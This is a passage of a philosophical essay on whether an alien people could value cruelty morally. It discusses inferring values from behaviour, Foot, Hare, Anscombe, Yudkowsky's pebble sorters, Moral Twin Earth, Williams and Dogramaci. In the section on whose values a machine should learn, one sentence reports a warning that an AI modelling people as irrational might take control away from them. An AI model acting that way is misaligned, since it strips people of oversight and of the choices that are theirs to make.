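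According to Chalmers, most theories of what an inner state represents rely on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Information can tell us what a state is about. If a pattern in the woman's brain appears whenever someone needs help, it probably has something to do with people needing help, but it could be sympathy, dread or glee. Researchers face a similar difficulty with artificial neural networks. They have trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the position of the pieces from inside a network that plays Othello. To train a probe, they need examples with known answers, which they can get in Othello by looking at the board. Chalmers notes that the method doesn't obviously extend to goals unless we have independent information about them.

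To tell sympathy from glee, we have to see how the state is used, which again relies on the assumption that people generally do what they believe will get them what they want. The physical facts therefore don't replace this assumption, but they can make it much more informative. Someone who grants it and can identify Alice's beliefs can tell which motive she has without waiting for another hand.

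The woman's feelings could break the tie on their own if we can recognise them in her brain by something other than what they make her do. If she felt dismayed every time she helped someone, for example, we would have a reason to think that she valued harming after all. Chalmers expects conscious states to be harder to read than beliefs and desires, because we would need a scientific theory of how physical processes give rise to them.

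### Assumptions that make values recoverable

Researchers who infer values from behaviour rule out the reversal by assumption, usually in the first few lines of the model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning, both of which assume that people choose to maximise their expected rewards. In the standard formula, the difference in value between two actions, counting their future consequences, is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the woman in the village, the logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.197. Helping gets the higher value because the formula does not allow b to be negative.

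Even then, the observer can't recover the rewards without further assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that if we set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability, those rewards will fit any conduct perfectly but need not be what the person values. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real odds, and that the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation is known. If they are wrong about the anchor, their model will still fit everything people have done so far, but it may fail when circumstances change. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine her rewards, up to a constant, if she maximises them in both.

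People who are still learning how to get what they want are a harder case. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that what we can infer about a learner's preferences depends on how we assume she learns. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best available policy shrinks towards zero, we can find out which action is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. We can recover those differences too if we assume that she chooses by a formula like the one above, with b zero or more, and that her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. Both models assume that people get better at pursuing what they value. On the reversed hypothesis, a woman who used to help half the time and now helps nine times in ten values harming and has been getting steadily worse at it.

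*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of people's social preferences, concludes more optimistically that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". It relies on a model of how values produce choices, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who ask what we could recover without one.

Other recent work suggests that behaviour would leave a good deal hidden even if we knew that people were competent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system chooses the action it considers best and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. The paper describes a medical system that has learned the effects of two treatments. Two models of how the disease works fit all the system's observed behaviour, but they favour different treatments for patients who also take a drug that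 holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper also proves that we can't tell from a system's behaviour alone whether it regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. The interpreter has the same trouble with the man who blames a woman for sharing fish, until the interpreter learns that he thinks the fish carry a sickness.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that these methods recover preferences but not the values that produced them. If Miriam gets vaccinated, the machine can record that she prefers to be vaccinated. But it can't represent that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu, so it can't infer that she values being free of flu.

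Every one of these assumptions will be slightly wrong about real people. For example, most methods assume that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, and psychologists have plenty of evidence against both. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that every model of human behaviour will contain such errors, and ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small or large error about values. They derive exact conditions for how far people can depart from the standard models before inferences about their values go wrong.

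### Whose values should a machine learn?

Suppose designers want a machine to learn the values of two villages. People in the first village share every catch, and people in the second eat alone. If the machine assumes that everyone acts on their values, it will infer that the villages disagree about sharing. If it assumes that people in the second village value sharing but keep giving in to greed, it will infer that the villages agree, and may start pressing the second to share. The designers can't infer either village's values from behaviour without assuming something about how people err, and that assumption partly determines how much moral disagreement they will find. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a machine that modelled people as irrational might conclude that it could best serve their preferences by taking control away from them.

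Once the designers know what each village values, they still have to decide what the machine should do. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that no amount of data about human behaviour can decide this, because people may be mistaken about what is right. Someone must still choose whom the machine should learn from, including who counts as a moral expert and whether "everybody" includes sociopaths. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true morality and build it in.

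The earlier question about error still arises here. Even if the elders of both villages consider a principle carefully and say they endorse it, the designers have to assume that people who say yes are usually in favour.

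## Whether just anything could be a moral value

The people of the valley might value cruelty without valuing it morally, just as people value speed and good looks. Philippa Foot thought that someone who called an act virtuous simply because it was harmful could not be making a moral judgement. She was attacking a view, common among philosophers in the 1950s, that a person's attitude makes a judgement moral and that this attitude can have any object.

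### What makes behaviour rude

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, points out that no one would describe a man as hearing all the evidence about the shape of the earth and then deciding for himself whether to call it round. Philosophers did describe moral arguments this way. Charles Stevenson thought that a reason for a moral judgement is a belief that happens to cause the right attitude, so in principle any belief could be a reason for any judgement. Hare thought that moral reasoning was deductive, as in "stealing is wrong, this is stealing, so this is wrong". But asking why stealing is wrong leads to a further principle, and eventually to one that a man simply asserts and his opponent simply denies. Foot complains that, on both accounts, nobody can show a man that he has ignored the evidence, because he decides for himself what counts as evidence.

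Foot uses the word "rude" to show that an evaluative word can have strict rules of evidence. "Rude" expresses fairly mild blame, but it applies only to behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Sometimes convention makes the behaviour disrespectful, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house. Pushing a person out of the way is disrespectful without any convention. Suppose someone says that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't believe that anybody minds. In Foot's view, he doesn't think it rude. He is only using the word, like a man who sits on a hard wooden chair and says that he is sitting on a pile of hay.

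One might reply that he has the attitude that "rude" expresses, since he scolds his children for walking slowly. Foot answers that he could not behave exactly as other people do about rudeness. He couldn't apologise for walking slowly himself, for instance, because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody.

Foot allows that a man may despise etiquette and refuse to discuss what is rude. He may give up moral words in the same way. But if he goes on using them, he can't choose his own grounds for applying them.

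### Pride and clasped hands

Foot extended the point to feelings in "Moral Beliefs" (1959). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) illustrates her argument with a gardener who is proud because he thinks his pumpkin has won a prize. When he learns that someone else's pumpkin won, he can't intelligibly stay proud of winning. A person can be proud only of something he sees as his own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. It would make no sense to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour without some special background, such as a stroke that had made the movement difficult.

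She then imagines a man who considers it a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour and praises others for doing it. Without more background, we might as well suppose he is playing a game. If he believed that the clasping kept off a plague, we would understand him at once.

Foot's argument, drawn from both papers, runs roughly as follows.

1. Some evaluative words apply only to things of a certain kind, as "rude" applies only to behaviour that gives offence.
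2. Some feelings also require a suitable object, as pride requires an achievement or advantage of one's own.
3. So a person's reactions do not by themselves show which evaluation he is making. It also depends on what he believes about the thing he is evaluating.
4. Moral evaluation is like this, because nobody can regard something as a duty or a virtue without some idea of why it matters.
5. It can matter in the relevant way only through some connection with human good or harm, and people cannot decide for themselves what counts as good or harm.
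6. Therefore, nothing can be a moral rule or a virtue for a people unless they see such a connection.

The examples of rudeness and pride support the first three premises well. Premise 4 is also plausible. If a people condemned a man but said that nothing was at stake in what he did, it would be hard to see what they were condemning him for.

Premise 5 goes much further. A people might forbid tormenting an animal because it harms the animal, or felling an ancient tree because it harms the tree. These look like moral rules, and neither has to mention human good. Markovits (2015), in *Summary: Philippa Foot on Relativism*, raises this doubt, asking whether every system of norms we would properly call moral is concerned with human good. The argument is safer if it requires only that people see some good or harm in what they praise or blame.

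According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot regarded the virtues as dispositions that generally benefit their possessors and other people. This is close to Hume's formula, and "benefit" can be stretched as easily as "useful". Foot tried to prevent that stretching by insisting that what counts as a benefit is not a matter of choice. A man who defends torture by saying that pain is good for people in the long run has to show what good it does them.

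In "Moral Beliefs" she also argued that everyone has a reason to be just. She thought we need the virtues as we need our limbs, because we can hardly get anything we want without other people's help. In 1972 she gave up the claim that morality gives everyone a reason to act, but she never abandoned her claim about what morality can contain.

The people of the valley say that burning the puppy was tavo because it suffered. Foot says that someone who thought a character trait was a virtue precisely because it does harm "would not even be a moral eccentric". If she is correct, the interpreter should translate "tavo" as something like "formidable" or "daring" instead of "right". The people of the valley could still praise cruelty, but Foot's argument shows that this praise would not be moral.

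### Favouring our own code

Foot expected critics to accuse her of using a definition to rule out moralities she disliked. She replies that nobody objects when we treat other institutions the same way. A rule that each person could invent for himself at will would not be a rule of etiquette in any language. Nor could a word be a legal term if people applied it without regard to any recognised authority. We can say this without favouring our own manners or courts.

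Foot also tests her criteria on Nietzsche, who said that he wanted to increase suffering. She takes it for granted that he was a moralist and says that any criteria that exclude him must be wrong. He connected suffering with strength and individuality, which we can recognise as goods even if we think it absurd to increase suffering for their sake. He did not just announce that he wanted more of it, or recommend it because it makes people absent-minded or puts lines on their faces. So Foot's limit allows for someone who disagrees violently with us about what is good for people, but excludes someone who doesn't think the question relevant.

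Foot's handling of Nietzsche suggests that we can recognise a moralist before we have worked out the criteria. She more or less accepts this. She says that anyone who tries to state the rules may get them wrong and exclude a real morality, and that the remedy is to look at the rules more carefully.

### A saucer of mud

Anscombe had already proposed a limit on what people can want. In *Intention* she imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks the natural response is to try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. If he rejects all such suggestions and says that anything can be wanted, she thinks he is talking nonsense.

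Anscombe's test is easy to pass. The man who wants the mud need only say what is desirable about it, such as that it feels cool on his hands. Satan passes when he mentions his liberty. Some pregnant women crave clay or earth and can't explain why, but "I'd enjoy eating it" would satisfy Anscombe. Velleman's example of a man who smashes his crockery because it is worthless is a harder case, and anyone persuaded by the example will doubt that there is even this limit on what a person can want.

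Valuing something usually involves more than wanting it. Unlike the addict who regrets buying heroin, a woman who values her garden is glad to care about it and would think it a loss if she stopped. Davidson uses "evaluation" for both wanting and valuing, but in a passage Lillehammer quotes, Davidson admits that there is no simple connection between what we would prefer to be true and our judgements of moral or other value. Still, he finds it hard to see how the two could diverge completely.

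Valuing something morally is different from wanting it or valuing it in some other way. The woman with the garden doesn't blame her neighbours for not having one. If she did, Foot would want to know what harm she thought they were doing. The man who clasps his hands may want to do it because it calms him, and may value it because his father did it too, but neither makes it a duty.

These limits have very different consequences for the valley. If people could want another creature to suffer only for the sake of some further good, the strangers' description of themselves would be false, and the interpreter would have to keep looking for the good they saw in the puppy's pain. They may simply enjoy the pain, which would meet Anscombe's test. They may also value cruelty as a sign of toughness and teach it to their children as other people teach a sport. Foot could accept all this and still deny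 that they have an alien morality.

### Hare's defence of form

Hare held that a judgement is moral because of its form, whatever it is about. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, he thought anyone who makes a moral judgement expresses endorsement of a prescription. A man who sincerely says "I ought to give back the net" is telling himself to give it back. If he could easily do so and doesn't, we doubt he meant it.

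The prescription must also be universal. If the man ought to give back the net, anyone else in exactly the same situation ought to as well, and he can't make an exception for himself or his friends. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare adds that people let their moral principles override their other principles. None of these requirements restricts what the principles can be about.

The requirement of universality is more demanding than it may sound. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare supposes that A owes money to B, that B owes money to C, and that the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. B would like to imprison A. But if B says that he ought to, he must accept that C ought to imprison him, which he probably won't, because he doesn't want to go to prison. Hare's argument relies on what B himself wants, without assuming that imprisonment is harmful or that harm is bad.

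The same question would embarrass most people in the valley. The man who sold his brother to slavers has to agree that his brother would have been right to sell him. If he sincerely agrees, Hare would class him as a fanatic, like a Nazi who sincerely says that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare thought such people were rare, but in 1963 he accepted that they could be consistent. He later argued that someone who fully imagined what it was like to be his victims would find it very hard to keep such a principle.

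Hare's account has considerable advantages. It explains why moral judgements guide what people do, whereas a list of harms might leave someone unmoved. It lets a people who call cruelty "right" disagree with a people who call it "wrong", as Hare illustrated with a missionary among cannibals. It also prevents anyone from winning a moral argument with a definition. If Foot persuaded the people of the valley that their praise of cruelty isn't moral, they could agree and go on burning puppies, because she would have told them only what to call their practice.

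Foot's main objection is that Hare's account lets in rules with no point. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recalls his suggestion that a man's moral principles are just the universal principles he acts on, and her counterexample of not treading on the lines of the pavement. This defeats the short version of the theory, but someone who avoids the lines doesn't usually think that everyone else must. In *Moral Arguments* she takes on a fuller version by imagining people who insist that nobody should run round trees left-handed or look at hedgehogs by moonlight. They follow these rules themselves, feel bound to urge them on others, and admit that the rules are completely pointless. She says that on Hare's theory these could be basic moral principles, with nothing more to say about them.

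Hare could accept this and explain that the example seems absurd only because we can't believe anyone would sincerely prescribe such a thing. He could add that real taboos often look pointless to outsiders. Someone who refuses to eat pork may give no reason except that God forbids it. But that is a reason, and the believer thinks something is at stake. People who follow the hedgehog rule say nothing is at stake. Foot seems right that the hedgehog rule could not be a moral rule, which supports premise 4. The pork example is awkward for premise 5, because a believer might obey the rule without thinking it does any human being any good.

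### Warriors and pacifists

Even if moral concepts have limits, peoples may disagree a great deal within those limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this against Foot as a dilemma about courage. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of what one believes to be good, nearly everybody admires it, but they may admire it in very different people. Warriors will honour a man who charges a line of spears, pacifists will honour a man who stands unarmed in front of it and refuses to move, and each people may think the other's hero a fool.

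Now suppose courage means facing death in battle, as Aristotle suggested. The warriors and the pacifists can agree about who has it, but the pacifists will deny that it is a virtue. So the two peoples share the value only on a broad reading of courage, and then they disagree about what counts as courageous.

Thin concepts raise the same difficulty. If "right" has enough content to exclude the valley's praise of cruelty, the people of the valley don't have the concept of right. A relativist can say that lacking the concept is a moral difference too, and a larger one than any disagreement about spears.

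The dilemma seriously weakens any attempt to refute descriptive relativism by analysing moral words, but it does less to weaken Foot's original claim that not just anything could be a virtue. Even on the broad reading, a man can't show courage by running away from a harmless puppy because it frightens him. But some of the valley's heroes could still count as courageous on that reading. A man who swims a flooded river to betray his friend has faced danger for something he thinks good, if someone can think cruelty and treachery good.

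Foot's defenders may also reply that, given what human beings are like, every people will value courage within fairly narrow limits. That may well be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from studying peoples rather than from the argument about the word "courage".

### What Foot later conceded

Foot returned to the subject in "Moral Relativism", a paper from the late 1970s that began with taste. As Markovits explains, Foot found relativism about good looks plausible. If the ancient Mexicans admired a man with a flattened head, "he is good-looking" could be true by their standards and false by ours, and we would not suppose that ours were the correct ones.

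This makes sense only if we and the Mexicans are both talking about good looks. Foot thought we could know that a society was talking about good looks even if it considered good-looking exactly those faces that we consider not good-looking. But she denied that a society could consider pretty exactly those faces that we consider not pretty. "Pretty" apparently describes a face too specifically for that. Markovits asks how we are supposed to decide which concepts are flexible in this way, and the difference between Foot's two examples is not obvious.

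Foot thought that even general moral words such as "right" and "good" are less flexible than "good-looking". She held that it is logically impossible to argue that Hitler's killing of millions of innocent people needed no justification. A people who seemed to argue this would not be talking about right and wrong, so they would not be mistaken about what was right.

She conceded that these limits might still leave some disagreements between cultures that nobody could resolve, and that moral relativism might be true to that extent. She thought nobody could yet say how far it extended, because morality is essentially about human good, and philosophers understood too little about happiness, human nature and human flourishing. In 1958 she had attacked the idea that any moral argument might end with two irreconcilable positions, but now she allowed that some might. Such cases could include the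 warriors and the pacifists, but not a people who praised harm as such.

### The pebble sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invents a species that poses a problem for both Foot and Hare. Its members think that nothing matters as much as building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but they can't say what makes a heap correct. They agree about small heaps, such as those of 23 or 29, but an ancient leader persuaded his followers that 91 was correct, and it took their descendants centuries to see that it wasn't. Two countries later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103, the prime factors of 1,957.

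A human reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which the creatures have missed. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. Most of the pebble sorters also assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine they build will recognize correct heaps and make them, and the story presents this as a mistake.

The pebble sorters have a morality by Hare's test, because they prescribe correct heaps to everyone, including themselves, and let nothing override those prescriptions. They also reason about hard cases and give up principles that turn out to be mistaken. But they seem to fail Foot's test, because they can't connect a heap of 23 with anything that would explain why it matters. Their pride is easier to defend, since building a very large correct heap is difficult, and a pebble sorter who managed it could be proud in much the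 same way as a mathematician.

Yudkowsky concluded in later posts that the pebble sorters are asking which heaps are prime, not what is right, and so are not discussing morality. The arguments that persuade them fit this view. The display of 19 and 103 settled the war because it was relevant to whether 1,957 was prime, and it would not be relevant to whether anyone should share a fish.

But "prime" is a poor translation of their word "correct". We can learn that 1,957 isn't prime and feel nothing, while they scatter treasured heaps and go to war over such questions. The translation applies to the same heaps but leaves out the role the word plays in their lives. The interpreter had the same trouble when she considered translating "tavo" as "wrong". Someone who thinks that a morality is whatever a people lives by, teaches and fights over will say that Yudkowsky has identified the objects of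 their morality and then denied that they have one.

It would help to know what the pebble sorters say about one another. Suppose one of them lies about the size of a heap, or scatters a neighbour's correct heap out of spite, and the others demand that he make amends. Their blame would look moral even to Foot, because the offender has deceived people or destroyed what a neighbour lived for. So the pebble sorters might have moral rules about heaps even if a correct heap had no moral value in itself.

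Foot could not add that correct heaps are good for pebble sorters just because the sorters want them so badly. If wanting something made it a benefit, the man who clasps his hands could turn his habit into a duty by caring about it enough. She would have to say what flourishing is for such a creature, and she had left that question open even for human beings.

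## Whether an alien morality disagrees with ours or has a different subject

If the pebble sorters are only asking which heaps are prime, they don't disagree with us about morality. Hare thought that human peoples could not so easily end up talking about different subjects. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives him their word for "good". The missionary applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to bold men who collect a great many scalps. They find his choices odd, but they understand that he is commending these people.

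Hare thinks the missionary and the cannibals have something to argue about, because "good" is the most general word for commending in both languages. If "good" named a quality, as "red" does, the missionary's word would mean something like "commits no murders" and the cannibals' word something like "takes plenty of scalps". They could then both be right, and would have nothing to argue about. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, he distinguished the meaning of a word like "good" from people's criteria for using it, and was concerned throughout his life that different cultures and generations should be able to communicate about morals.

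Hare translates a moral word according to whether people use it to commend or to condemn. He would presumably translate "tavo" as "right" even in the valley, and say that its people oppose us on almost everything. But as Davidson observed, people can oppose each other without disagreeing about anything. Many philosophers also want to say that the missionary and the cannibals have beliefs that can't both be true. For that, their words would have to be about the same thing, and it isn't obvious that they are just because both are used to commend.

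### Moral Twin Earth

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its inhabitants speak English and call the liquid "water". Most philosophers accept that their word refers to XYZ. When they say "Water isn't H2O" they are right, and they aren't disagreeing with our chemists.

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a moral version of the story to challenge the philosopher Richard Boyd. Boyd thought that a word refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, so that over time they tend to say true things with it. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another, but a different property regulates their use. On Boyd's theory, their "wrong" refers to something other than wrongness,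 just as "water" on Twin Earth refers to something other than water. Horgan and Timmons think this is the wrong result, because we would naturally say that the inhabitants disagree with us about what is wrong, not that they are talking about something else.

In *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018), the philosopher Robert Williams retells the story with two communities. People in Utilitas blame anyone who produces less pleasure than they could have. People in Kantopia blame anyone who acts on a principle that they could not will as a general law. A Kantopian says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many others, and a citizen of Utilitas says it isn't. They seem to contradict each other.

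Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues and his congressman, but much less sure that the ancient Egyptians disagreed with the Aztecs about whether it was "permissible" to cut the heart out of a human sacrifice. His doubt seems reasonable, and it suggests that Williams's example is so persuasive because most readers have met people who think like the citizens of Utilitas and people who think like the Kantopians, and have heard them argue. An intuition about those two communities may therefore be weak evidence about the valley.

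### Making people right or making them reasonable

To get beyond intuition, we need a theory of what makes someone's words and beliefs about one thing rather than another. Dogramaci compares two such theories, both of which philosophers have called "the principle of charity". He asks what makes an interpretation correct, whether or not anyone is trying to interpret.

On the first theory, which Dogramaci calls Truth-Max, the correct interpretation of a person is, within certain constraints, the one that makes as many of his beliefs true as possible. A person can still be seriously mistaken. If kidnappers put a man's brain in a vat overnight, he wakes up with mostly false beliefs about where he is, though his memories are still true. Dogramaci thinks the best reason to accept the theory is that we attribute beliefs to people partly to learn from what they tell us, which works only if their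 beliefs are usually true.

According to the second theory, David Lewis's Rationality-Max, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's beliefs and actions as rational as possible, given his evidence. We also attribute beliefs to predict and explain what people do, and this theory suits that purpose. The two theories can give different results because a belief can be reasonable but false, like the party guest's belief that the man with the martini glass was a philosopher.

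Under Truth-Max, the right interpretation of the strangers in the valley is the one that makes most of their judgements true. Since they apply "tavo" to cruelty and treachery, that interpretation takes "tavo" to pick out cruel and treacherous acts. It is then true that burning the puppy was tavo, and nothing the strangers say about it contradicts us. If the inversion were complete, "tavo" would apply to exactly the acts that our word "wrong" applies to. Dogramaci identifies the content of a predicate with the things it is true of in every possible situation, so the two words would have the same content. The odd result is that the strangers would agree with us about every act while celebrating the ones we condemn. Truth-Max by itself depends only on what people apply a word to, not on what they use it for.

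The implications of Rationality-Max for the valley depend on what it is rational to believe and feel. Williams has worked this out in the most detail.

### Sally and Suzy

Williams first argues that a correct interpretation must do more than make a person's attitudes consistent. Lewis had shown that for any sensible interpretation of someone, there is a deviant one that agrees with it about everything in her immediate surroundings but gives her no opinions or wishes about anything further away. Both explain everything she does and make her equally consistent. Williams therefore requires that the correct interpretation represent people as responding to reasons as they should. On this standard, it counts against an interpretation if it gives someone a basic desire for a saucer of mud.

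Williams then considers Sally, who has a concept, W. When she judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W, she blames him for it unless she thinks he had an excuse. When she judges that his tactical voting was not W, she doesn't blame him for it. Williams argues that W must be the concept of being wrong.

1. The correct interpretation of Sally is the one on which she responds best to reasons.
2. That interpretation makes the link between her judgements about W and her blame as reasonable as possible.
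3. It is reasonable to blame someone directly, with no further step, on judging that he acted wrongly and without excuse. It is not reasonable to do so on judging that his act had some other feature, unless that feature guarantees that the act was wrong.
4. It is reasonable to withhold blame directly on judging that an act was not wrong. It is not reasonable to do so on judging that the act lacked some other feature, unless all wrong acts have that feature.
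5. So W refers to wrongness.

Premise 4 excludes interpretations that are too narrow. Suppose W meant "deceiving someone out of self-interest", and all such acts were wrong. Sally could reasonably blame Harry for an act that was W, but she could not reasonably withhold blame merely because his act was not W, since it might have been wrong for another reason.

To show how much error the argument allows, Williams supposes that Kant was right about what makes acts wrong and that Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She has thought about a range of cases, argued them through with friends and family, and reached a reasonable but false conclusion. If W meant "fails to maximise pleasure", more of her beliefs would be true, but she would be blaming people directly for something that is not in itself a ground for blame. Williams thinks reasonableness matters more here than accuracy, so W means "wrong"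 and Sally is often mistaken about what is wrong.

Suzy also blames people for whatever she judges to be W. However, she infers "this was W" directly from "this didn't maximise pleasure", and nothing could make her stop. This inference is unreasonable if W means "wrong", and her blame is unreasonable if W means "fails to maximise pleasure". No interpretation makes sense of both habits, so Williams accepts that there may be no definite fact about what her concept refers to. He regards her as a very unusual case.

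Other philosophers have tried to explain the intuition about Moral Twin Earth without relying on blame. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson suggest that wrongness is a "reference magnet", a property so basic that people can refer to it even if they apply their word for it very badly. Williams replies by imagining a community of egoists, who think that the right act is always the one that best serves the agent's own interests. Self-interest may be just as basic in economics or psychology as wrongness is in ethics. If so, the egoists' word would refer to self-interest and everything they said about it would be true, even though we seem to disagree with them.

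### Are the people of the valley more like Sally or Suzy?

Williams's argument concerns blame, so in the valley it applies first to the word "neshi". The strangers blame the woman who nursed her neighbour because they judge her act neshi. If they resemble Sally, "neshi" means "wrong", their judgement is false, and they disagree with us.

Williams discusses a similar case. Sarpek is a Klingon, one of the warrior aliens in *Star Trek*, who lives by a code of personal honour and the elimination of impurity. He blames a woman called Theresa for her kindness. Perhaps, given his upbringing, this is the only conclusion he could justifiably have reached, and he would be ignoring his reasons if he didn't blame her. He is then in the same position as Sally. Or perhaps nobody can reasonably hold such depraved beliefs, in which case he may be more like Suzy, and it may be indefinite whether he is thinking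 about wrongness. Williams also considers the possibility that Sarpek judges reasonably but still ought not to blame her. Williams thinks Sarpek would mean "wrong" in that case too, because no other interpretation would remove the fault. He leaves it to moral philosophers to decide which description is correct.

The strangers say that burning the puppy was tavo because it suffered, and they give no further reason. This looks like one of Suzy's inferences. But a child in the valley hears it from adults who have always been right about canoes and wells, and she may be reasonable to believe them. So the children may definitely disagree with us about right and wrong, even though there is no definite fact about what the first people to teach the code were talking about. This conclusion is awkward because these people all use the same word and correct each other's use of it.

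The valley also tests Williams's explicit assumption that everyone has the same reasons for blaming wrongdoers, whatever they want. Boyd and Peter Railton think that moral reasons depend on aims deeply rooted in human nature. If they are right, Williams says, his argument still works for everybody who has those aims. But the people of the valley seem more likely than anyone to lack those aims.

### A different concept for each community

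Dogramaci thinks Suzy is much less unusual than Williams supposes. Jeremy Bentham believed utilitarianism was true by definition, so he made her inference deliberately. People who think eating a pork chop is fine don't usually consult a theory first. Dogramaci says the same of the average homophobe, who may cite a religious doctrine when pressed but probably didn't reason from it.

Williams has a partial answer, because he allows that someone with no general theory can reasonably judge particular acts to be wrong on particular grounds. So the dispute is about what makes a moral belief reasonable, rather than how often people consult theories, and some philosophers' views would make Sally unreasonable too. Elizabeth Harman thinks people can listen to arguments, trust sensible authorities and think hard, and still have no justification for a false moral belief. Kieran Setiya thinks the basic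 evidence for a moral view is non-moral facts, such as the fact that an act harms somebody. On his view, Sally's belief goes against her evidence however hard she has tried. Dogramaci doesn't defend a theory of moral evidence, and concludes only that Rationality-Max doesn't establish by itself that distant communities disagree. This seems right, and Williams agrees that his results depend on disputed moral premises.

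Dogramaci's own proposal, conceptual diversity, starts from Truth-Max. On this view, any community that coherently uses a word of moral praise or blame has its own concept, which is true of the things to which the community typically applies the word. When an Aztec says that it is permissible to cut out a victim's heart, he is right. An Egyptian who thinks the heart should stay in the mummified body says that it is not permissible, and he is also right because he is using a different concept. Dogramaci compares this with food. The Aztecs had true beliefs about avocados and none about olives, and the Egyptians had true beliefs about olives and none about avocados, but this doesn't mean that they disagreed about fruit.

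The American philosopher Sharon Street points out that evolution might have given us any of a vast number of moral outlooks, including one on which killing infants is laudable. If these outlooks contradict each other, nearly all of them are mostly false, and we would be extraordinarily lucky if ours were the true one. Dogramaci calls this a moral lottery, and he wants to avoid it by showing that each outlook comes with its own concepts. People with different outlooks could then all be right, and we would not need to have been lucky.

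Dogramaci assigns concepts to communities rather than individuals because people defer to others in their use of words, so a racist congressman can't make his opinions true by using "wrong" in his own way. But this creates a difficulty about reformers. Suppose that everyone in a country has always thought slavery permissible, and one woman begins to say that it isn't. If "permissible" is true of whatever her community typically applies it to, she seems to be wrong. Dogramaci could reply that her community is larger than her country, or that the constraints on Truth-Max rule out this interpretation. But he admits that the boundaries of moral communities are hard to specify, and he leaves the constraints open.

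Dogramaci would say that the valley's word "tavo" expresses a moral concept that isn't ours. Foot would have said that praise of harm as such is not moral praise at all. Dogramaci says his project owes something to her, but he is far more permissive. He allows that a community might have had moral concepts with which it truly praised people for screaming at purple things.

### Harman, Street and the missing relatum

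Moral relativists also think that both peoples can be right. Dogramaci discusses Street and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who both defend relativism about reasons. Harman and Street say that the truth of a remark like "Her pain is a reason for him to stop" depends partly on his own moral framework or values. People used to think that such a remark related only a fact, a person and an action.

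Harman models his account of moral judgements on Einstein's physics. People once thought that two events were either simultaneous or not, but Einstein showed that simultaneity depends on a frame of reference. Harman thinks it would be "mean-spirited" to conclude that all earlier judgements about simultaneity were false, so he interprets them as true relative to a frame. He treats moral judgements the same way because he thinks that some moral disagreements can't be rationally resolved, and that the best explanation is that both sides are right relative to their own frameworks. Dogramaci sees this as an application of Truth-Max. The philosopher Paul Boghossian objects that Harman is being charitable about what people judged but uncharitable about what they thought their judgements meant.

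Dogramaci thinks Harman and Street have overlooked his own alternative. If x is a fact, y a person, z an action and m a moral framework, the difference is one of logical form:

Relativism: Reason(x, y, z, m)

Conceptual diversity: Reasonₘ(x, y, z)

On the relativist's account, people who speak of reasons are partly speaking about m, a community's moral framework. On Dogramaci's account, m determines which concept the community's members are using, but they are not speaking about m. Similarly, the truth of "Snow is white" depends on what the words mean in English, but the sentence is about snow, not English.

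The difference shows up if we imagine that the Roman emperor Caligula loved torturing people and that all his values were fully consistent with this. Street accepts that such a man would have no reason to stop. Dogramaci finds this absurd. On his view, the meaning of our word "reason" doesn't depend on Caligula's values, so Caligula has a reason to stop, whatever he himself thinks.

Harman would probably find it hard to tell the man who sold his brother that he ought not to have done it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman thinks this kind of judgement applies to a man only if he already has some motivating reason to comply. He is likely to have such a reason only if he has implicitly entered into an agreement with other people, and in the valley, the man and his neighbours have made no agreement that protects brothers. On Dogramaci's view, the interpreter can simply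 say that the man ought not to have done it, but the man can reply, just as truly, that it was tavo.

On Dogramaci's view, therefore, we don't have to qualify our own condemnation, which is an advantage over relativism. But the view has a problem like the one Boghossian finds in Harman. If the people of Utilitas and Kantopia believe they are contradicting each other, conceptual diversity implies that they are mistaken.

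### What people say about distant judges

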